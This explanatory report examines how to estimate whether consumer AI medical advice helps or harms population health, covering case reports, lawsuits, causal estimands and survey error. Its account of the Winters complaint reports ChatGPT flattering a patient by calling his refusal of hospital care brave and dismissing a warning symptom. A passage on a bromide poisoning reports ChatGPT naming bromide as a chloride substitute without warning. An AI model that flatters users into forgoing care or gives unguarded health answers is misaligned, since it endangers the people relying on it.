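# Estimating the net population health effect of consumer AI medical advice

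## Consumer AI medical advice and what single cases can show

Consumer AI medical advice is health information or recommendations that a member of the public gets from an AI chatbot or an AI search summary, with no clinician in between. People ask what a symptom might mean, whether a test result should worry them, how to take a medicine and whether to go to hospital. Some credit a chatbot with saving a life, while others, or their families, blame one for a poisoning, a missed blood clot or a death.

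The net effect of consumer AI medical advice is the health that people gain because of it minus the health that they lose because of it, summed over the whole population. Most people encounter the question of whether the advice does more good than harm through individual stories, so this section begins with what a story can and cannot establish.

### The products

The best-known sources of consumer AI medical advice are general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They run on large language models, which generate text in reply to whatever the user types. Users can ask about chest pain in the same text box where they ask for a recipe.

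In 2026 several companies added health versions of their chatbots. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January and, according to *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), released it more widely in the United States on 23 July. Users can connect their medical records and fitness data to it, and OpenAI reports that its models receive extra training on health. *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, 2026) lists rivals with similar functions: Claude for Healthcare, Microsoft's Copilot Health and Perplexity Health. Users may not always know which version they are getting. When Pu and colleagues selected the health version and submitted 50 patients' questions, it activated for only 42. All eight exceptions concerned somebody else's health, so a person asking about a parent's symptoms may well get the ordinary chatbot.

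AI search summaries are paragraphs of generated text that a search engine such as Google places above its list of links. A user may read one without having decided to consult an AI.

### How advice can change health

Medical advice affects health only through what people then do or don't do, most directly through whether and how soon they seek care. Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than a patient needs, such as telling someone with a stroke to rest. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than a patient needs. It does less harm per person (a lost day, a bill, or a needless test that occasionally causes a complication), but it can affect a great many people.

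In West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a survey run with Gallup, 14% of recent users reported skipping a visit to a health professional that they would otherwise have made, because of what the AI had told them. A skipped visit is not harmful in itself, since some of those visits would have been unnecessary, although others would have caught a health problem.

People also treat themselves with diets, supplements and pharmacy remedies, and change how they take prescribed medicines. Even accurate information can harm people who do this. Barnhart gives the example of patients who cannot afford their drug and ask what happens if they miss a dose. If they are correctly told that one late dose carries little risk, they may conclude that rationing is safe.

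The last way AI advice can affect health is by changing the consultation. Patients arrive with a list of questions or a suspected diagnosis, and the doctor orders a test or changes a prescription as a result. Nearly half of the users West Health surveyed felt more confident about talking to a professional or asking questions. That confidence can improve the consultation, but it can also lead a patient to argue a doctor out of the right treatment.

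On every route, the effect of the advice is the difference between what happened and what would have happened to the same people without it, which is called the counterfactual. In Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here*, Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, put it this way, "The question is without it, what would you have done?" A person might have seen a doctor, searched the web, asked a sister who is a nurse, or done nothing.

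Nobody observes what would have happened to users without the AI's advice. Comparing them with non-users is a poor substitute because of confounding, in which the effect of the advice is mixed up with the effects of other differences between the groups. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain have more heart attacks than people who don't, but they would have them even if the chatbot gave no answer. When the health problem itself leads people to use the AI, this bias is called confounding by indication.

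*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an October 2026 lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who died of a seizure. Her family alleges that ChatGPT had coached her in lowering the dose of her epilepsy medicine. Lowering the dose of such a drug is well known to bring on seizures, so the mechanism is credible. But Wan's medicines had begun to fail around 2021, leaving her with seizures almost every day, and she started using ChatGPT in 2023. Someone that ill is more likely to rely on a chatbot and also more likely to die of a seizure, regardless of the chatbot's answers. The family may be right that ChatGPT's advice caused her death, but the order of events alone is not enough to establish it.

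### A poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes the most cited case of harm. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and staff placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

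The patient's blood chloride measured 126 millimoles per litre, above the normal maximum of 108, while his sodium was normal. This pattern suggested that another substance had falsely raised the chloride reading, as bromide can. After talking to poison-control specialists, the clinicians diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. A dedicated test measured his bromide level at 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a reference-range maximum of 7.3.

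As the man improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the literature dealt only with reducing sodium, so he decided to cut out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt with sodium bromide, bought online, for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

The medical evidence here is about as strong as a single case can provide. The laboratory measured the poison, his symptoms matched it and faded with treatment, and two weeks after discharge he was still well without antipsychotic drugs. The evidence about the AI's role depends on his own account. The clinicians had no access to the chat record, and they write that they will never know for certain what answer he received. They infer from the dates that he used either ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer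 included bromide. It noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes his account believable, but his actual question is still unknown, and the clinicians suspect that the swap he read about was meant for some other purpose, such as cleaning.

The claim that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT is even less certain. The clinicians are surely right that a medical expert would have been unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute, but nothing suggests that he was choosing between ChatGPT and an expert. He was reading on his own. He distilled his own water, and his diet was so restrictive that he was short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. Without a chatbot, he might have come across bromide on a chemistry page, or he might have found no substitute and given up. The second seems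 more likely, since bromide is an odd substitute to come across, but this is a guess.

### Two rescues and a delay

Rescue stories tend to be less well documented. OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) describes one of the better documented cases. The patient, Lauren Bannon, had first been dismissed and then given a diagnosis that did not fit. She typed months of symptoms and blood results into ChatGPT, which suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland. That answer prompted an antibody test, which came back high. Scans followed, and a biopsy revealed thyroid cancer. Bannon had surgery and radioactive iodine, and she believes the treatment came in time to stop the cancer from spreading.

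The biopsy result and the order of the tests are facts, although the public learned both from the company that sells the product. The claim that the product rescued Bannon is an inference. It assumes that doctors would otherwise have found the cancer later, but Bannon had been pressing for an explanation for months and might have reached the same antibody test another way. It also assumes that the delay would have mattered. Some thyroid cancers spread, but many small ones grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and finding one of those early leads to an operation without extending the patient's life. The sequence of events does not show which kind a patient had.

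A more dramatic story spread online in September 2026. TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke* retells a stranger's Reddit post about a father who kept dropping his chopsticks at dinner. His right hand was numb, his mouth looked uneven and his speech sounded strange. Then he seemed to improve, and the family was inclined to let him sleep it off. ChatGPT said he might be having a stroke and urged emergency care even though the symptoms were passing, as a doctor would. The Reddit post is the only evidence that it happened this way.

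*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient in Switzerland with a temporary blockage of the blood supply to the brain, often a warning of a full stroke, who relied on a mistaken assessment from ChatGPT and got treatment late. The illness is nearly the same as in the previous case and the chatbot is the same brand, but the result was the opposite. The words "caused by" in the title imply that this patient would otherwise have gone to hospital sooner. That may be true, but people whose symptoms come and go often wait without consulting AI, as the family with the chopsticks very nearly did.

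### A lawsuit over blood clots

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). The filing, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), quotes his conversations with ChatGPT at length. It is one side's account, and no court has yet tested its claims.

According to his lawyers, Winters had a dizzy spell at home on 4 June 2025 and asked ChatGPT about it. Four days later, a worse one made him leave the pulpit mid-sermon. Emergency medical staff examined him and told him his condition appeared stable. He then spent about five weeks largely confined to a recliner. ChatGPT's replies attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure and heart rate, and approved of the reclining. On 13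 July he had a massive pulmonary embolism, with blood clots in both lungs. Hours earlier he had told ChatGPT that his groin was tender, and it had replied that this was "not something dangerous".

If the quotations are accurate, they show that Winters received the advice he describes, though his lawyers chose the passages from a year of conversation. Nobody can show as much in the bromide case. The effect of the advice is less clear, because the doctors' opinions in the complaint support two accounts of the harm. The doctors concluded that the embolism developed because he moved so little, which would mean that the advice to stay in the chair helped cause it. They also thought that his earlier symptoms might have come from a series of smaller clots. If clots were already causing his dizziness in early June, they formed before he started using the recliner, and ChatGPT's part was failing to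 send him for a diagnosis. The emergency staff who saw him in person had not made that diagnosis either. Both accounts could be partly true.

It is just as hard to know what Winters would have done without ChatGPT. Before he used it, he had spent years with doctors who he felt dismissed his symptoms, and many hours researching them online. On some days he was too dizzy to walk, which would have kept him in the chair without anyone's advice. But his wife is a registered nurse, and members of his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital. When he told ChatGPT this, its reply praised his choice to stay at home as brave. This exchange is probably the best evidence in the complaint that the advice made a difference, because it shows ChatGPT encouraging him to stay at home while other people were pushing him towards care.

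Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. That response may matter a lot in court, but it is irrelevant to the size of the health effect, which depends on how people actually use the product.

### Why cases give neither a rate nor a sign

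Even if every detail of these stories were true, they would not show how often the advice harms people, or whether it harms more people than it helps.

Estimating how dangerous the chloride question was requires knowing how many people asked it and how many of them went on to eat bromide. One poisoning among ten people who asked would be far more alarming than one among ten million. OpenAI might be able to count the questions from its logs, but a hospital cannot, because it sees only the people who fall ill.

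The count of published cases is no more reliable than the denominator, because people select which cases to publish. OpenAI publishes stories from patients who are grateful to ChatGPT, and law firms publish stories from clients who are suing. Medical journal editors favor unusual cases, such as a poisoning that doctors associate with the 1920s, and Reddit users favor stories with good endings. In West Health's survey, 11% of recent users believed that an AI had given them unsafe advice, and 22% felt that it had helped them spot a problem earlier. Those users represent 66 million American adults, so the percentages correspond to about 7 million and 14 million people. These figures measure opinions about advice and are weak evidence of health effects. Still, the published cases are a tiny fraction of either group and were not randomly sampled.

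Selective publication of cases can even reverse the sign of the apparent net effect. In a hypothetical example, the advice saves 1,000 people and kills 100. If one death in ten becomes public but only one rescue in a thousand does, readers will see ten deaths and one rescue, even though the advice saved ten times as many people as it killed. If the two publication rates were swapped, a product that kills more people than it saves could appear beneficial.

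Rescues are hard to detect because the harm they prevent may leave no evidence. A stroke treated in time may cause no lasting damage. If a blood pressure check leads to treatment that prevents a heart attack, no record shows it, and nobody can identify the person who would have had one. Some harms are just as hard to detect. A man dies at home after a reassuring answer, and no one checks his phone. A woman has a needless biopsy after an alarming answer, gets an infection and puts it down to bad luck.

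Then there is coincidence. Take the 66 million adults who used AI for health in a month, and a disease that strikes 1 in 1,000 adults a year. Assume that AI has no effect whatever and that users fall ill at the average rate. The number of users who get the disease in that same month is

66,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/12 = 5,500.

Each of these 5,500 people has a recent health conversation on their phone. Their case can be told as a rescue if the chatbot urged a visit to the doctor, or can lead to a lawsuit if it offered reassurance. Blood clots in the veins and lungs are about as common as the disease in this example, as are many other diseases, so new cases of both kinds appear every month. The true overlap could be larger or smaller than this estimate. Younger users would lower it, and people who consult a chatbot because they already feel unwell would raise it. Those people will also have asked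 about the symptoms that turned out to matter, which makes the match between conversation and illness look like much stronger evidence than it is.

Coincidence becomes a less plausible explanation as the illness gets rarer. For a disease that strikes one adult in a million each year, the same calculation gives five or six users a month, and hardly any of them would happen to have asked about its cause. The bromide case therefore deserves more weight than its single patient would suggest. Chance is not a serious explanation when a man discusses replacing chloride and then develops bromide poisoning, though it remains one for more common illnesses such as cancers, strokes and clots.

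### What cases are good for

Drug regulators have used this kind of evidence for decades. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, and analysts search the reports for a drug and an illness that appear together more often than expected from the rest of the database. They treat such a pairing as a signal, or a reason to investigate. They don't use it to estimate how often the drug causes the illness, because they don't know how many people took the drug without trouble or how many reactions went unreported. To assess a single report, they ask whether the illness began after the patient took the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped, and whether something else explains it better.

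By those standards, bromide is plainly what made the man ill. He says he consulted ChatGPT before he began eating it, which meets the standard for timing, but there is little other evidence that ChatGPT led him to do so. Even so, the case shows that a mechanism for harm exists, because a person can take the name of a chemical from a chatbot's answer, buy it and eat it for three months without involving a pharmacist or doctor. The case also made his question an obvious one to test chatbots with, which few people would have thought of before. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes putting it to four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the mistake, but Illingworth criticised the answers for what they left out.

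Signals about chatbots become outdated much faster than signals about drugs, because a drug's molecule stays the same and can be retested, while a chatbot changes within months. After a family sued over a fatal overdose, OpenAI replied that the conversations had taken place on a version no longer available, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The reply is self-serving but relevant, because the product is often gone by the time a case reaches a journal or a court. A chatbot's answers also depend on the person asking. Winters's lawyers say that the replies he got drew on stored details about his faith and his earlier conversations. Nobody outside the company can put his questions to the ChatGPT he was using, and Pu and colleagues, who mention his lawsuit, point out that outside researchers have no standard way to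 recreate that kind of personal setting.

The AI Incident Database, a public website, already collects some cases. Anyone can submit an article or paper, which is filed as a report under the incident it concerns. The bromide paper is there in abridged form. Because several reports can describe one incident, a count of reports reflects press coverage more than what happened to patients, and the database shares the selection biases of the press and journals. It is useful as a list of things that have gone wrong at least once. A report that researchers could use would include the whole conversation, the product and its version, what the person did next, and their best account of what they would have done otherwise.

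Poison centres hear about cases that never reach a newspaper, but the bromide case suggests their records can miss a chatbot's role. The clinicians consulted Poison Control while they were still diagnosing the man, and he told them about ChatGPT only later, as his mind cleared. A record of that call would have mentioned suspected bromide poisoning but not ChatGPT. The clinicians recommended that doctors keep AI tools in mind when they ask patients where they get their health information.

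## Defining the effect and measuring AI use

Estimating the net effect requires a precise definition of the effect and a count of the people who received the advice, neither of which a single case can supply. The question "Does it help or harm?" is too vague to define the effect. One study might find that ChatGPT gets people with chest pain to hospital sooner, another that it causes the average user to lose money and sleep, and both could be right. Epidemiologists avoid this ambiguity by stating an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. An estimand specifies the people, the exposure, the comparison, the outcome and the time period.

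### Average effect, effect on users and total

For any one person, let Y(1) be their health if they use AI for medical advice and Y(0) their health if they don't, with higher values meaning better health. The effect of the advice on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two ever happens, so researchers estimate averages over groups instead. The average effect over a whole population is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

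where E stands for the average. It compares a world in which everybody uses AI for medical advice with one in which nobody does. The effect on users averages over only those people who choose to use it:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1].

Here A is 1 for people who use AI and 0 for people who don't, and the vertical bar means "among". Multiplying the effect on users by the number of users gives the population total. With N people in the population, of whom a share P(A = 1) use AI, it is

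N × P(A = 1) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1].

The total and the average effect can have opposite signs. Suppose health is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health counts as a fraction. In a hypothetical country with 264 million adults, roughly as many as the United States, 30% use AI for medical advice and gain 0.001 QALYs each, or about nine hours of full health. The other 70% would lose 0.001 QALYs each if they used it, perhaps because they would consult their good doctors less. The average effect is 0.3 × 0.001 − 0.7 × 0.001 = −0.0004 QALYs, a loss. The population total includes only the people who use AI, so it is 264 million × 0.3 × 0.001, a gain of about 79,000 QALYs.

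Anyone judging what the products have done so far needs the total effect. A health service that plans to make a chatbot the first point of contact for every patient needs something closer to the average effect, because it would extend the advice to people who had avoided it.

A net effect near zero could mean that the advice changes almost nothing, or that it saves thousands of people and kills thousands of others. A useful estimate therefore gives the gains and losses separately as well as their sum.

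### What a study has to specify

A chatbot's effect on users depends on who they are. It may be the only source of advice where doctors are scarce, but elsewhere it may replace something better. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. An AI model, not a clinician, rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies in 15,555 health conversations, and the scores measure apparent risk rather than harm. The model rated about one conversation in five as high-risk, but in every country more than half of the users had at least one such conversation. Risk per conversation and risk per person are different estimands, and a headline could fairly use either.

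The type of question matters at least as much. In the same study, 33–48% of conversations about symptoms or existing conditions were high-risk, compared with 8–12% of those seeking general health information. An average over all health questions therefore depends on how many are of each type. In West Health's survey, about as many recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise (59%) as about physical symptoms (58%). A study that pools these questions could report a small average effect and miss a large one among people with symptoms.

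The model version also matters. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the high-risk share rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. This is weaker evidence of worsening advice than it appears, because they scored each conversation by its worst reply. Longer conversations would therefore look riskier even if each reply were just as safe. People may also have brought harder questions to models they had come to trust. The product kept changing after their data ended in February 2026. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that OpenAI announced in June that the default model for free users now performed about as well as its most advanced models on OpenAI's own health evaluations. A study that followed free users from May to July would average over two versions of the product.

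Whether a chatbot appears to help or harm can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose 70% of people with a minor stroke would reach a doctor within a day if they asked a chatbot, compared with 65% if they used a search engine, 85% if they rang a nurse line and 50% if they consulted nobody. The chatbot then raises timely care by 5 percentage points relative to the search engine and by 20 points relative to consulting nobody, but lowers it by 15 points relative to the nurse line. The net effect should be measured against what people would have done without the chatbot. If 60% would have searched, 30% would have consulted nobody and 10% would have rung the nurse line, 62.5% would have reached a doctor within a day, so the chatbot's net effect is a gain of 7.5 points.

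Researchers also have to choose an outcome. Death matters most and is recorded, but it is so rare among people asking everyday questions that a study needs an enormous sample to detect a difference. Timely care is common and quick to measure, but it is only a means to better health. Costs and anxiety can worsen even when survival and timely care improve. For example, a chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to an emergency department would get people with bleeding in the brain treated sooner, but it would also greatly increase bills and worry. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) can combine survival and quality of life on one scale, but someone must first decide how much weight to give a week of anxiety. Financial costs still have to be counted separately.

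The last choice is how long to follow people. The harm from a missed heart attack appears within hours or days, while the harm from false reassurance about a changing mole may take years to appear. Some results look beneficial at first and harmful later. For example, finding a slow-growing thyroid cancer looks like a success at one month, but after ten years it may appear to have led to an unnecessary operation.

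A fully specified estimand might cover US adults who ask the free version of ChatGPT about a new symptom in October 2026. It would be the average difference in their QALYs over the following year between asking ChatGPT and doing what they would otherwise have done. This is much more specific than asking whether AI medical advice helps or harms, and it covers only one product in one month.

### Exposure without use

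The formula for the population total assumes that one person's use of AI doesn't affect anyone else's health. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026), Parikh, McCormick and colleagues explain why that assumption fails. They borrow a distinction from air pollution research, where ambient exposure is a pollutant's concentration in the shared air and personal exposure is what one individual breathes in. For AI, personal exposure means choosing to use a tool directly, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure means the algorithms that reach people whether or not they choose them, by ranking their search results, sorting emergency patients or deciding insurance claims.

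Much of that ambient layer falls outside consumer AI medical advice, but the distinction is still useful because a person who has never opened a chatbot may live with someone who has. AI search summaries fall between the two categories, since the user chose to search but did not choose the AI. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear.

The simplest kind of spillover occurs when someone asks about another person's health. OpenAI estimates that Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about another person's healthcare in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Launches Free ChatGPT Workshops for Caregivers in Five U.S. Cities* (2026). In three of the four countries that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, women asked about a dependent much more often than men did. In Nigeria, for example, these questions made up 11%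 of women's health conversations and 1% of men's. When a mother asks about her baby's fever, the survey records her as the user, but the effect falls on the baby. A study that compares users' own health with non-users' will miss that effect.

Other spillovers reach strangers. If chatbots send many people to emergency departments needlessly, everyone there waits longer. Comparing users with non-users cannot detect this harm, because the longer wait affects both groups equally and cancels out of the difference. The net effect therefore needs a broader definition. Let **a** stand for the real pattern of who uses AI and **0** for a world in which nobody does. The net effect is then the sum, over every person i in the population,

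Σ [Yᵢ(**a**) − Yᵢ(**0**)],

which counts the baby and the people in the waiting room along with the users.

A second standard assumption is that everyone who receives a treatment receives the same one. This fails for a chatbot because its answers depend on who is asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the same replies rated twice, once alone and once alongside what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness. With this context, the share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations that had seemed safe turned out to be unsafe for that user. For example, advice about lifting weights is harmless to most people but can harm someone recovering from surgery. Answers will probably differ more between users as more people connect their medical records to ChatGPT.

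An average effect is still meaningful, but it describes the mixture of answers that people received in a given period and may not apply to next year's mixture. Parikh and colleagues note that the most rigorous experiments so far tested models that newer ones have surpassed. They compare those experiments, which used a single task and a short follow-up, to judging a diet by one meal in a laboratory.

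Their most important finding is that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes. Polls can show who uses AI and how often, but not whether users end up healthier. The nearest substitutes are opinion questions such as West Health's. Parikh and colleagues propose routinely measuring AI use in population health studies, as researchers already do with diet, physical activity and screen time.

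### How many people use it

The total effect on population health is the average effect per user multiplied by the number of users, so an error in one matters as much as the same percentage error in the other. Published estimates of use in the United States range from 17% of adults to about 60%.

The health policy research organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 US adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, including 29% for physical health. In May it instead asked 2,480 adults how often, if at all, they used AI tools or chatbots to find health information. Of these, 7% answered every day, 13% at least weekly, 9% at least monthly, 31% occasionally and 41% never. In total, 29% used them at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Most of that rise came from weekly and monthly users, while daily use rose only from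 6% to 7%.

*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports the West Health-Gallup figure of 25%, from a survey of 5,660 adults in late 2025. Parikh and colleagues use AmeriSpeak, a panel run by NORC at the University of Chicago. Of its 1,163 respondents in 2025, 57% used generative AI for some personal purpose and 17% used AI for health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives a much higher figure, citing a company survey in which three in five US adults had used AI for their health or healthcare in the past three months.

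| Source | When | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues (AmeriSpeak) | 2025 | Health-related AI use, such as symptom checkers and fitness apps | 17% |
| Raynes and Maese | Oct–Dec 2025 | AI tool or chatbot for health, past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF | May 2026 | AI for health at least monthly | 29% |
| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | AI for physical or mental health, past year | 32% |
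| KFF | May 2026 | AI for health at least occasionally | 60% |
| OpenAI | Reported Jan 2026 | AI tools for health or healthcare, past three months | 60% |

Differences in question wording explain much of the spread. KFF ran two polls about ten weeks apart. In one, 32% of respondents said they had used AI in the past year, and in the other, 60% said they used it at least occasionally. Use cannot have nearly doubled over that spring. "Occasionally" has no time limit, so people who had asked AI a single question could easily choose it. The 29% monthly figure and the 32% yearly figure are also hard to reconcile if taken literally, because almost everyone who had used AI in a year would have to be using it every month.

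The surveys also differ in what they count as AI and as health. Among West Health's recent users, 61% had used a general chatbot and 55% an AI tool built into web search, such as Google's summaries. Counting only general chatbots would lower West Health's estimate from 25% of adults to about 15%. AmeriSpeak's health category covers symptom checkers and fitness apps, so someone who asked ChatGPT about a rash might have reported it as internet search instead. OpenAI's "health or healthcare" category includes billing and insurance claims, which are not medical advice.

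The remaining difference is in who answers. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes OpenAI's research as including a survey of ChatGPT users. If that survey produced the three-in-five figure, it is a share of people who already use the product, and its agreement with KFF's 60% is a coincidence. Even careful surveys leave some figures unexplained. West Health projects that 14% of recent users, or 14 million people, skipped a visit because of AI. That would require 100 million recent users, but West Health's headline figure is 66 million.

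Surveys also disagree about who the users are. In the AmeriSpeak data, health-related use is highest among Black adults, at 30%, and lowest among Hispanic adults, at 9%. Parikh and colleagues predict from this that Black Americans will feel the health effects of AI first. But KFF found no difference by race or ethnicity in use for physical health, and its June 2026 report shows higher health-related use among Hispanic adults than among white adults. Parikh and colleagues warn that their figures for each group come from small samples. Larger samples are needed before making the prediction.

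If AI search summaries count, a reasonable central range for a rough calculation is that 25–30% of US adults use AI for medical advice in a typical month. That range is a poor basis for estimating how many people used a chatbot to decide whether to seek care. In KFF's March poll, 16% of adults said they had done that in the past year.

### Counting people, messages and countries

Company figures are easy to misread because they count different things, although they should be better than surveys because they come from records of actual use. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide were about healthcare, that one in four of its 800 million regular users (200 million people) sent such a message each week, and that more than 40 million people did so each day. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure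 of 230 million people a week for the wider category of health and wellness.

Forty million users a day add up to 280 million person-days a week, or about 1.4 days for each of the 200 million weekly users. So most of them probably ask on one or two days a week, and a heavy user who consults ChatGPT constantly, as Scott Winters did, is unusual.

Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* reported the global daily figure as an American one. That would be about 15% of US adults on a single day, twice the share who told KFF that they use any AI tool for health daily. Ten months later, OpenAI published its figure of 40 million weekly US messages about other people's healthcare, which differs from the global figure in geographic scope, period and unit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) notes that the later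 figure counts messages, not caregivers, and that the company gave no details of how it identified them.

Shares of traffic are even less useful. Practical advice made up 28.1% of requests in OpenAI's October 2026 data, as covered in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). A share can fall while the number of people asking rises, and converting it into a number of people requires knowing the total number of requests and how they are spread among users.

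### Unnoticed and forgotten use

People can only report AI exposure that they noticed. In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information in the past year, and 32% had used AI. Even if every AI user also searched, at least 36% of adults searched and did not report using AI. Any of them may have read a search summary without realizing it was AI, or without thinking it worth mentioning. Under a broad definition that counts these summaries, exposure over the year could range from about a third of adults to more than two thirds.

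Self-reports also contain memory errors, because some people forget questions they asked and others place an older question within the past month. Parikh and colleagues note that people misjudge their own digital behaviour and recommend checking self-reports against data collected automatically from phones.

These errors are called exposure misclassification, and their effect on an estimate follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that 30% of people truly used AI for medical advice. A survey detects 80% of the true users, which is its sensitivity, and correctly classifies 95% of the non-users, which is its specificity. Among 1,000 people there are 300 users and 700 non-users. The number who report use is

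300 × 0.80 + 700 × 0.05 = 240 + 35 = 275,

and 240 of those 275, or 87.3%, are real users. The other 725 report no use, but 60 of them, or 8.3%, are users who forgot or never noticed. Each group is a blend, so the gap between them shrinks. A risk difference is the risk of an outcome among users minus the risk among non-users. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, then

measured risk difference = (0.873 − 0.083) × true risk difference = 0.79 × true risk difference.

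If 12 in 1,000 users and 10 in 1,000 non-users have a bad outcome, the true difference is 2 per 1,000, but the survey shows about 1.6. Errors of this kind move the estimated harm or benefit towards zero without changing its sign. They shrink the estimated population total further because the survey also undercounts users. With 27.5% of people measured as users and the difference multiplied by 0.79, the estimated total is 72% of the true total.

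Misreporting shrinks the measured difference much more when the exposure is rare. Suppose sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 5% of people are true users, as might happen if the question concerned one kind of symptom in one month. More than half of those who report use are then mistaken, and the measured difference falls to 45% of the true one. Narrowing the question to the cases that matter most can therefore leave researchers with a survey too inaccurate to answer it.

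The rule about the sign holds only if errors in reported AI use are unrelated to the outcome, but people who fall ill have a reason to go back over what they did. Suppose AI has no effect, and 1% of users and non-users alike become seriously ill. Everyone's answers are as accurate as before, except that ill users remember their use 95% of the time instead of 80%. The apparent risk of illness is then 1.16% among people who report use and 0.94% among the rest, a 24% higher risk for reported users. Asking about AI use before anyone falls ill removes this bias.

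### What company records could add

If researchers knew a survey's sensitivity and specificity, they could correct for ordinary misclassification, in this example by dividing by 0.79. To measure sensitivity and specificity, they need records of what people actually did, and AI companies hold most of those records.

Company logs can show AI use in detail that survey respondents could not supply from memory. For *How people use Copilot for Health*, Microsoft researchers Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 de-identified conversations from January 2026 into 12 kinds of request. About one in five conversations concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* reports that people ask about symptoms and managing conditions at twice the rate on phones as on desktop computers.

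But the logs cover only some conversations. *Chatbot health use reveals personal and practical needs* notes that the Copilot data exclude enterprise, educational and commercial accounts, so a worker who asks about back pain on an office account is missing. Non-users are missing too, and Parikh and colleagues liken research on such data to studying the effects of smoking using only people who buy cigarettes. One account may not match one person's use, because a user may consult two chatbots or share an account with a spouse. Most importantly, the log usually stops when the user closes the window. Other sources, if any, record whether the user then went to hospital, threw away their tablets or felt better the next morning.

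Outside researchers have partly worked around this. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked users to export their own histories and linked each one to the person's age and gender, which company reports leave out. Health made up between 5.4% and 11.6% of conversations, depending on the country. But the participants came from an online crowdworking site and had to be willing to sell their chat histories, so the percentages may not apply to other people. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a trial with patients, researchers had direct access to the chatbot's logs and could match 1,192 exchanges to 956 medical visits. This links advice to care, but only for a chatbot in a trial, not for the ones that millions of people use at home.

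OpenAI may now be able to make the same link at scale. It has access to both the conversations and at least part of what happened afterwards for users who connect their medical records to ChatGPT. Those users are a selected group, and connecting their records does not mean they have agreed to take part in research.

Parikh and colleagues argue that companies should have to share such data, with privacy protections, and call for independent audits and registries of AI exposure modelled on drug safety networks. Drug makers must monitor their products after sale and report to regulators, which gives outsiders some independent evidence, whereas AI companies control the data needed to study them. Privacy is a serious obstacle. 77% of adults told KFF that they worry about the medical information people give to AI tools, although 41% of those who use AI for health had uploaded some of their own.

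As a smaller step that needs no new law, a national health survey could ask a sample of its respondents for permission to read their chatbot exports and link them to medical records. The exports would show how accurately people report their use, and the records would provide some of the outcome data that current surveys lack. Companies could also help, with little risk to privacy, by publishing weekly counts of users, not messages, by country, age group, type of question and model version.

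## Estimating what people would have done without AI

The effect of AI medical advice depends on what the person would have done without it, so even a complete record of who used AI and what it told them would not give the net effect. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with tightness in his chest to see a doctor within two days. If he would otherwise have ignored the tightness, the advice gets him examined. If he would have called an ambulance, it delays treatment for a possible heart attack. The advice changes nothing if he would have learned much the same thing from a web search or a relative.

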